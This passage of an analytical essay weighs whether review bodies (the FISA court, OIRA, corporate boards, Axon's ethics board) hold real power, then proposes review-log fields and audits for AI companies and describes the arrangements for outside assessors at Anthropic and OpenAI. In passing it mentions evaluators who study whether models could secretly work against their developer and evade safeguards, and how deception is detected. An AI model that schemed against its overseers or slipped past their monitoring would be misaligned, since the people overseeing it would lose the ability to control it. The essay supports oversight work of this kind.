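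When Walton first wrote, in July, the court had just begun to count such changes. He gave the first results in October. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the government's information or to the powers it received. That figure, which excludes corrections of typing errors, is about eleven times the modification rate in the 2012 statistics, although the two don't measure quite the same thing.

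Walton acknowledged that the figure was imprecise. Most of the exchanges were informal, so deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call." He also had a stake in the figure, since the court was under heavy criticism. He thought the three months were typical, but had no earlier count to compare them with.

### The dispute over the rubber stamp

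Clarke argued that the approval rate did not support either side, because the government would win almost every time whether the court was strict or lax, as the veto model predicts. The government chooses which requests to bring, and a rejected request wastes its time and embarrasses it. After tens of thousands of requests, its lawyers know what the judges want, and in doubtful cases the court tells them before they file.

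Clarke tested this against other proceedings in which a judge hears only one side. Courts approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests that state and federal agencies made for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let police delay telling people about a search. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, had explained its approval rate by the low standard of proof that the law sets. Clarke replied that courts would then approve a smaller share of requests where the standard is higher, and that they don't.

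These comparisons can't show that the surveillance court is strict, because ordinary judges might be rubber-stamping wiretaps too. Clarke found that objection credible, but thought it shifted the argument from this court to the general drawbacks of hearing only one side. A difference between the proceedings also weakens his comparison. Vladeck (2013), in *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner*, pointed out that a criminal defendant can later ask a court to throw out wiretap evidence, and wrote that no surveillance court order had been invalidated this way. An agent who expects a defense lawyer to attack a wiretap has a reason to prepare the request carefully, even if the judge who approves it barely reads it.

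Vladeck was responding to *The Data on FISA Warrants* (Brenner, 2013). Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, took Walton's figure as proof that the court "bounces a quarter of the government's applications". That is an overstatement, because the 24.4% includes cases in which the government merely supplied more information. Vladeck agreed that the court was not a rubber stamp, but noted that a question about privacy procedures is very different from a cut in the surveillance itself, and that Walton's figure did not show how many changes were of each type.

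Other critics object to the role the law now gives the court. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher, 2016) argues that amendments passed after the September 11 attacks have left the court less able to act as an impartial check on the intelligence agencies. Its first author, former vice president Walter Mondale, had served on the Senate committee whose findings led Congress to create the court. A high modification rate doesn't answer the paper's criticism, because judges can apply a weak law strictly.

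### Two counts of the same year

In 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act changed the statistics on the U.S. foreign intelligence surveillance courts by requiring annual figures for applications submitted, granted, modified and denied. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes them in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts applications from the draft stage, so if the government drops one after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed, it records a denial.

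It also defines a substantive modification, with examples that include a new reporting requirement, a changed description of the person or phone line under surveillance, a stricter rule on handling the information collected, and a shorter authorization. If the court approves some targets and rejects others, the office counts the decision as a partial denial.

The Justice Department (2026) published both counts for 2025 in the same letter to Congress. They cover requests for electronic surveillance and physical searches.

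| | Final applications only | Counting from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 254 | 257 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | None reported | 3 |

The three extra applications in the second column are probably the three full denials, which the government would never have filed in final form. The court changed about 3% of applications by the first count, and changed or refused 100 of 257 (39%) by the second.

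By the second count, the court modified or partly denied 79 of the 307 comparable applications it decided in 2024, or 26%. The number of changed applications rose in 2025 even though the total fell, so the smaller total can't fully explain the higher rate. Judges may have become stricter, or the government may have submitted weaker or more ambitious drafts. A reader would need to see some of the drafts to tell which.

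Even the fuller count misses part of the court's influence. It leaves out cases in which the government added facts to satisfy a judge but the proposed order stayed the same, and requests that agents never drafted because they expected to lose. In March 2026 a former chief judge was still defending the court against the old charge that it is a rubber stamp, saying that its judges often make agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). The draft-stage figures support that claim, but they don't distinguish a shortened wiretap from an extra progress report.

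### White House review of regulations

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, reviews important draft regulations from most federal agencies. It checks the agency's estimate of costs and benefits and whether the rule fits the president's priorities. It has 90 days, which can be extended by 30, and an agency generally can't publish a rule during the review. OIRA can clear the rule, with or without changes, or return it for reconsideration. The agency can also withdraw it.

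The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) returned no rules to agencies from 2017 to 2025. A return is the closest thing it has to a veto. The yearly totals in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, which come from OIRA's own counts, add up to about 4,300 reviews.

| Outcome, 2017 to 2025 | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared with changes | 3,600 | 84% |
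| Withdrawn by the agency | 359 | 8% |
| Cleared without changes | 273 | 6% |
| Other, such as rules with a legal deadline | 77 | 2% |
| Returned | 0 | 0% |

The office that never returned a rule let only one in sixteen through unchanged. Its record resembles that of the second of the three hypothetical Microsoft programs, which refused no cases but changed most of them.

A rule counted as "changed" may have had only a few sentences corrected. A 2003 study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, is good evidence for this. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011), the auditors examined 85 rules and found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third. Its most common effect was to suggest changes to the preamble, the part of a rule that explains it. If later years were similar, a large share of the 3,600 changed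 rules would have changed very little. Still, an office that significantly affected a third of important regulations would have real influence. The study is old and its sample small, so it can't provide a reliable rate for 2017 to 2025.

The number of returns also depends on how officials choose to use their power. The Congressional Research Service described OIRA as a "counselor" under President Clinton and a "gatekeeper" again under George W. Bush, when it sent more return letters. Clinton's 1993 executive order was the basis for its reviews in both periods. Under Bush, the office was mainly using its existing authority more visibly, so a comparison of returns alone could overstate how much its authority had grown.

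### Withdrawals and unfinished reviews

Withdrawals are an imperfect guide to hidden refusals because many have another cause. Agencies withdrew 30 rules in January 2017, 67 in January 2021 and 71 in January 2025, all months when the presidency changed hands. Those months account for 168 of the 359 withdrawals in nine years, probably because new administrations pulled their predecessors' drafts, largely regardless of what OIRA's reviewers thought of them.

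Some of the other withdrawals may well have been refusals in effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA can encourage an agency to withdraw a rule. When OIRA returns a rule, it must publish a letter explaining the problems, but an agency that withdraws one doesn't have to explain why publicly, as the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, has pointed out. The group argued that this gave the Obama administration a convenient way to clear out prominent rules that had been stuck in review. Requiring explanations for refusals can therefore reduce the number of recorded refusals, because a quiet request to withdraw is less trouble for everyone involved.

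A return would count as a veto, although OIRA writes in the return letter that it does not necessarily oppose the rule. The letter describes the rule as one that would benefit from further consideration.

Delay is even harder to see in the figures, because OIRA publishes the length of a review only when it ends. A rule that has been stuck for two years doesn't affect the average until it is released. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* shows average review times rising sharply from 2012 and includes a warning that the statistics lag behind the true length of current reviews. Ballotpedia listed 98 pending actions on February 2, 2026. If the White House were holding one of them because it disliked it, that action would not appear in the table.

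### The minutes of eleven company boards

Company boards rarely let outsiders see their minutes, so researchers usually have to infer what directors do from public events such as a chief executive's departure. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses complete, uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each person said. They span 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and run to 4,758 pages.

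Miriam Schwartz-Ziv read the minutes and classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, checking her coding at least twice. She noted for each whether the directors voted with the chief executive, asked for more information, or took an initiative. A minor initiative was a small change to a proposal, such as approving a lease with revised details. In a major initiative, the directors helped design the action. At one company, they spent two meetings examining which employees should receive a company car, compared the rules with those of other firms, and wrote a new policy.

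On average across the eleven companies, the directors voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative on 8.1%, though just over half of the initiatives were minor. They did at least one of these three things on 19.2% of issues and in 63% of meetings. The same boards can therefore look active or passive, depending on whether someone quotes the 63% or the 2.5%.

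The vote count also gave a poor idea of individual disputes. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board told the chief executive to write a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's intervention verged on a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget. The second board had given way, but a list of votes would suggest that it had been satisfied.

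Approvals could also hide a difference in effort. Two boards considered expensive early retirement plans. One approved its plan almost at once, after the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it. The other already had a detailed breakdown but held its approval until the next meeting, by which time it had learned which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire in their place. Both plans went through, so the two reviews would look the same in a log of outcomes.

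Directors opposed the chief executive on 1% of business issues, compared with 4.5% of questions about staff and benefits. Perhaps chief executives prepared business proposals more carefully. But some of the biggest decisions never came to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement and told the board afterward. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

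The minutes and short interviews with directors also showed that boards had forced out chief executives in ways the public could not have seen. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive that year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two of those cases the board forced a departure that could have passed for voluntary. One chief executive found another job after directors made clear that it was time to go, and the company announced the move and thanked the executive for a significant contribution.

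Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied only eleven companies, all in Israel and most under state control. The directors earned a fixed fee of $185 to $350 a meeting, and the researchers expect that stronger financial incentives would make directors elsewhere more active. One person did all the coding, and another might have separated minor initiatives from passing comments differently. The minutes also omit conversations outside the room and often don't show whether directors received the information they asked for. Earlier interview studies of large American companies also found directors reluctant to confront the chief executive, so the low rate of opposing votes is probably not unique to Israel.

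### Axon's ethics board

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise the company, so its record consists of its recommendations and what the company did next, with no vetoes.

In June 2019 Axon's ethics board published a report advising against face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was too unreliable. The board wanted it to work equally well across races and genders before anyone reconsidered. Axon accepted the advice and announced that it would not sell face-matching products for its cameras at that time, though it would continue its research. The board may have changed the company's mind, but Axon also had commercial reasons to wait, since San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition a few weeks earlier.

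The board's advice on drones is a better test because Axon wanted to do something the board opposed. The members spent about a year considering a small trial in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser, and in the spring of 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against it. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones that schools could use against attackers.

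The plan for armed drones in schools went well beyond the police trial that the board had rejected. Nine members resigned within days of the announcement, explaining their reasons in a public statement that included the vote, and Smith paused the project. He may have been responding to the resignations or to the wider outcry over the plan, and the two are hard to separate. The vote itself had not stopped the company. The members had more effect once they made their disagreement public, but resigning was a step they could not repeat.

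Axon has since returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith described the test as early-stage field research rather than a product launch, which fits the wording of the 2019 promise. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the news agency he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. Most of the people who gave the 2019 advice had left more than three years earlier.

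## Records that would settle the question

The US surveillance court looked far less compliant once officials counted changes to draft applications. An AI company could similarly make its review log more informative by starting each entry with a team's earliest plan instead of the version it submitted.

### Eight fields for a review log

A good log would have one entry for every proposal, including the ones that teams abandoned. The table lists eight fields for each entry and shows what an outsider should expect to find if the reviewers are powerless and what to expect if they have upstream influence.

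| Field | Powerless review | Upstream influence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before any contact with reviewers | Much the same as the launched product | Weaker safeguards than the version submitted |
| Date of first contact | Often just before launch | Often months earlier, with questions about what would pass |
| Disposition | Nearly all approved as submitted | Nearly all approved as submitted |
| Required changes and their importance | Few, cheap or already planned | More at first, then fewer as first submissions improve |
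| Dissenting votes | None, or dissents that change nothing | Few, and a dissent often leads to a change |
| Overrides, with reasons | Common if reviewers still object, none if they have given up | Rare, with specific reasons |
| Bypasses found later | No consequences | The company stops the product until reviewers have seen it |
| Whether the team met conditions before launch | Often late or forgotten | Nearly always |

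Companies come closest to publishing the disposition, which is the least useful field for choosing between the two explanations.

The earliest plan is the most useful field and the hardest to obtain. Suppose a team plans a coding agent in January that can delete files without asking the user. In March a colleague writes that the reviewers will never accept this, and the team adds a confirmation step. The team first talks to the reviewers in April and submits the agent in June. A log that starts in June, or even in April, would show only that the reviewers approved an agent with a confirmation step as submitted. The January plan would show that the design had changed, and the colleague's message would show that the team changed it because of the reviewers and not, for example, because a customer wanted it. The best plan to keep is probably the one the team wrote to get staff or money for the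 project, before it had much reason to think about review.

Companies should rate the changes their review bodies require as well as count them. A company could give 1 to a change in wording, 2 to a new warning or setting, 3 to a limit on what the product can do or who can use it, and 4 to a change that delays the launch by more than a month. Someone outside both the product team and the review body should assign the ratings, because teams may exaggerate what they gave up and reviewers may exaggerate what they achieved.

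Each reviewer should enter a recommendation before the head of the group signs the official one. Otherwise a log could omit a disagreement like the one over Bard, in which the head of Google's review team overruled her own staff. The reasons for overrides also help show whether executives considered the objections. An executive who enters "business need" every time is probably not weighing them, while one who cites a new test result has at least read them.

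When a team launches without a required review, the reviewers can't log the bypass because they don't know about it. An auditor has to find it by comparing the list of launches with the list of reviews. The reason for a bypass is ambiguous, because the team may have thought the review was meaningless or feared the result. The company's response after finding out is better evidence than the bypass itself.

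Compliance with reviewers' conditions is easy to check. Suppose teams fail to meet 5% of conditions before launch when the reviewers have real authority and 40% when they don't. If a company's reviewers set 20 conditions in a year and teams met all but one before launch, that record is almost 800 times as likely if the reviewers have real authority as if they don't. This comparison works only if the conditions require work the teams hadn't already planned, because teams would do planned work on time whether or not the reviewers had authority.

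### Two companies without a veto

Two invented companies each review 40 proposals in a year, and neither review body refuses any.

| Disposition | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 38 | 12 |
| Approved with changes | 2, both minor | 24 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 4 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 |

Company A's reviewers required changes to 2 of 40 proposals (5%), while Company B's required changes to 60%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. If A's reviewers had been as likely as B's to require changes, the probability of their doing so in two or fewer of the 40 reviews would be less than one in a trillion.

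If B's log counts only changes that were conditions of approval, B's reviewers can require teams to make changes. Friedrich's rule requires one visible case, and B has 24. But the log doesn't show how much the changes mattered, and all 24 could be as minor as extra lines in a user guide.

B's teams may also have added flaws to their proposals so that they could fix them when reviewers objected. A team that wanted to launch with safeguards at level 4 on the ten-point scale from the earlier model could submit level 2, then accept 4 after the reviewers objected. The log would record a substantial change. A team at A that submitted 4 at once would launch the same product, but its log would record an approval as submitted. If B's teams had added such flaws to 15 of the 24 changed proposals, the reviewers would really have altered nine of 40, or a little under a quarter.

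Padding is still weak evidence that B's reviewers have some power, because a team that could ignore them would gain nothing by staging a concession, unless the company wanted its log to impress a regulator.

The four withdrawals could be hidden refusals, in which case B's reviewers in effect turned down 10% of proposals, or the four customers could have changed their minds. The dates of the objections and withdrawals would help show which, because a team that withdrew two days after the reviewers objected was probably avoiding a refusal.

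Company B's reviewers might change more proposals than company A's because B builds riskier products. If A sells software for sorting invoices and B sells agents that control factory machines, equally strict reviewers would change far more proposals at B. A fairer comparison would use only proposals with similar risks.

Company A's log could come from reviewers who have no power, who are easily satisfied, or whose demands every team has learned to meet. Suppose an outside auditor reads the earliest plans for the ten riskiest proposals at each company. At A, teams added a serious safeguard to eight of the ten before submission, and messages from the time show that they expected the reviewers to insist on it. At B, seven of the ten had such a safeguard in the earliest plan, but the teams removed it before submission and the reviewers required them to restore it. A's reviewers would then have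 much more influence than B's, even though the recorded decisions make B's reviewers look more influential.

The auditor might instead find that nothing changed at A between the earliest plan and the launch. That would rule out most upstream influence, but the auditor would still have to find out what A's reviewers had wanted.

### Tests that are harder to fake

Once teams know that auditors read early plans, they can pad those too. Some tests depend less on what a team chooses to put in its proposal.

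One proposal is for teams to predict objections in writing. Before contacting the reviewers, a team gives an auditor a list of the objections it expects and any design changes it has made because of them. Suppose a team expects five objections and has already dealt with three. The reviewers then raise the other two and one the team missed. An ordinary log would contain three objections, and the auditor's list would add the three the reviewers never had to make. If the reviewers were powerless, teams would list few objections, or would list several and change nothing.

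The auditor could also ask the reviewers, without showing them the list, what they would have refused. If they would have accepted a feature the team removed, the team misjudged them, as in Bachrach and Baratz's rule of misanticipated reactions. A team that wants to please the reviewers could credit them with safeguards it would have built anyway, so the auditor would still need dated design documents. No AI company has announced that its teams make such predictions.

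An auditor could test the reviewers directly by writing a proposal with a serious hidden flaw and having a cooperative product team submit it as its own. A body that catches 90% of such flaws has a 59% chance of catching five out of five, while one that catches 30% has about a 0.2% chance. Five planted proposals a year would reveal a lot about whether reviewers notice problems. To test the reviewers' authority as well, the auditor would have to keep the test secret from executives and see whether they backed a refusal.

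In 2009 Congress's audit agency tested three medical research review boards by sending them a fake plan to try a surgical gel on patients, and one approved it. Sending fake proposals to the review bodies at AI companies remains only an idea. The closest practice is testing monitoring software, which OpenAI has done with the evaluator METR. Reviewers might resent being deceived, and the test would fail if they found out about it beforehand.

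Outside reviewers already compare early and final versions of documents, though mostly documents about risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, one covering the section as METR first received it and the other covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. In the original review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

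A comparison of the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report was more revealing. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low. It also thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version would not have known how close the judgment was.

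OpenAI has published a partial record of how it responded to outside advice on gpt-oss, the open-weight model that Altman delayed in July 2025. OpenAI had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous it could become in the hands of a malicious user, and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors commented on tests and could not block the release, so none of this counts as a modification. But OpenAI could use the same format for its Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations it doesn't publish.

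### What the law already requires

Medical research boards have had to keep records like these for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule 21 CFR 56.115 covers boards that review trials of drugs and medical devices. Their minutes must show who attended, what the board decided, and how many members voted for, against or abstained. They must also give the board's reasons for refusing a study or requiring changes, and summarize how it settled disputed issues. The board must also keep the proposals and its correspondence with the researchers. It must hold the records for at least three years after the research ends, and the agency's inspectors may read and copy them.

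These duties cover perhaps half of the eight fields. A companion rule bars a hospital or university from approving a study that its board has not approved, so an override would be illegal. The main gap is the board's influence on studies before they are submitted, because the rules don't require it to keep drafts that researchers changed or dropped. Board minutes also aren't normally public.

No law requires an AI company's review body to keep minutes of this kind. The closest thing is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories commit to track the key decisions in their risk assessments and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. For each model, they also explain to the office why they find the risk acceptable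 and how they decided to go ahead. The code does not require them to record votes, dissents or early drafts, so a company could comply without disclosing that half its reviewers had opposed a decision.

California's frontier AI law, which also created the internal reporting channels, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each major new model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework does not have to show how often the company has refused a release.

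Some voluntary promises go further, including OpenAI's promise to document its advisory group's decisions. But a company can change its own policies, and outsiders can't verify a promise about records that only employees can see.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to the text reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), part of the evaluators' role would be to verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments. That description is broad enough to include the Responsible Scaling Officer's approvals.

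Anthropic was the first to grant this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive it. The company had also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports.

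The old terms were much stricter on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review entirely or redact any part of it, but Anthropic made no redactions. Under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was heavily redacted. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

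This doesn't mean that Anthropic became more secretive. The earlier reviewers worked only from the company's risk report, while the later ones saw far more sensitive material, so a right to redact mattered more in their case.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16. The table draws on the terms quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its own agreement.

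| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
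| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can take the dispute to the committee. This gives Kolter's committee a source of information that doesn't depend on executives' briefings.

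Apollo Research is more awkwardly restricted because it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told an assessor that the advisory group had opposed a launch, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then have much the same difficulty as with Kolter's refusal to discuss his committee.

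NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might include informal warnings that never reach a review log. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to draw a conclusion about OpenAI's models or safeguards.

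None of the four has the job of studying how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Transluce will see some safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough. These may give the reasons for a decision but need not include the objections. METR's published work at Anthropic also concerns models, research speed and the quality of risk reports, though it has come closer to internal decisions at least once. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review among the non-public evidence it received. So Anthropic has already shown an outsider some of its staff's criticism, and could do the same for its release decisions.

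Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. This method would suit veto and escalation records. For example, a company could claim that its reviewers required a substantial change to at least a fifth of high-risk proposals last year. An assessor with the log and the early plans could check that in a few weeks.

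Gyges doubts that METR could be a real check. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften a finding, as did the reviewer in the earlier model who wanted level 6 but signed at 4. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that it hasn't softened everything, but a regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

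### Objections to opening the log

A complete log would contain trade secrets, because a proposal may describe how a company trains a model. But most of the eight fields contain little technical detail. The date of a reviewer's objection or the number of dissenting members would not help a competitor build anything, so Anthropic's reason for its November redactions would seldom apply to those fields.

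Where details matter, an inspector can check redactions without revealing the hidden text. METR (2026) examined all five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding of the risk. It also found that one passage labeled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. California's law gives readers some protection too, since a company that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

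Security is a stronger objection. An attacker might learn which filter doesn't work from an entry that explains why reviewers refused a model. Each inspector is also another target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

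Delaying publication deals with much of the first problem, because a company can fix a filter before anyone reads about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for such fixes before they publish. To reduce the risk of theft, inspectors can work on the company's premises and leave the files there. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. But delay is a drawback when the subject is a launch, because outsiders who learn two years later that an executive overrode the reviewers can judge the company but can't do anything about the product.

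Reviewers may also speak less freely if they expect someone to read the minutes. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which began publishing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, with a delay of about five years, after a dispute in 1993. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after the change and found signs that members conformed more but also prepared better. Their measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more. A company's reviewers might react differently, since the chief executive can remove them more easily than a president can remove a central banker. The log could give the number of dissents and the reasons for them without names, although colleagues in a group of six would probably guess who dissented.

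Gaming is the hardest problem. If regulators treat a high rate of required changes as a sign of strong review, reviewers will ask for trivial changes and teams will add flaws for them to find. If regulators penalize overrides, executives will persuade reviewers to withdraw their objections. The rule that OIRA must explain a returned regulation may have similarly encouraged quiet withdrawals. Regulators could avoid setting a target for any single number, and inspectors could choose which cases to examine only after the year ends, when it is too late to tidy the files.

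A company could publish only totals and let the inspector examine the individual cases. For example, it might report that it reviewed 62 high-risk proposals, approved 20 as submitted and 34 with changes, recorded five withdrawals and two refusals, and overrode its reviewers once. It could also report how many of the 34 changes were rated 3 or 4 and how many products launched without review.

Totals protect confidentiality poorly when there are few cases. If a company reviews five flagship models a year and reports one refusal, journalists will soon work out which model it was. Several companies could instead pool their figures and report, for example, two refusals among 20 flagship models. Such cooperation has a precedent in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. A pooled figure would hide which company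 had the weakest reviewers, but the inspectors could tell each company's directors how it compared with the others.
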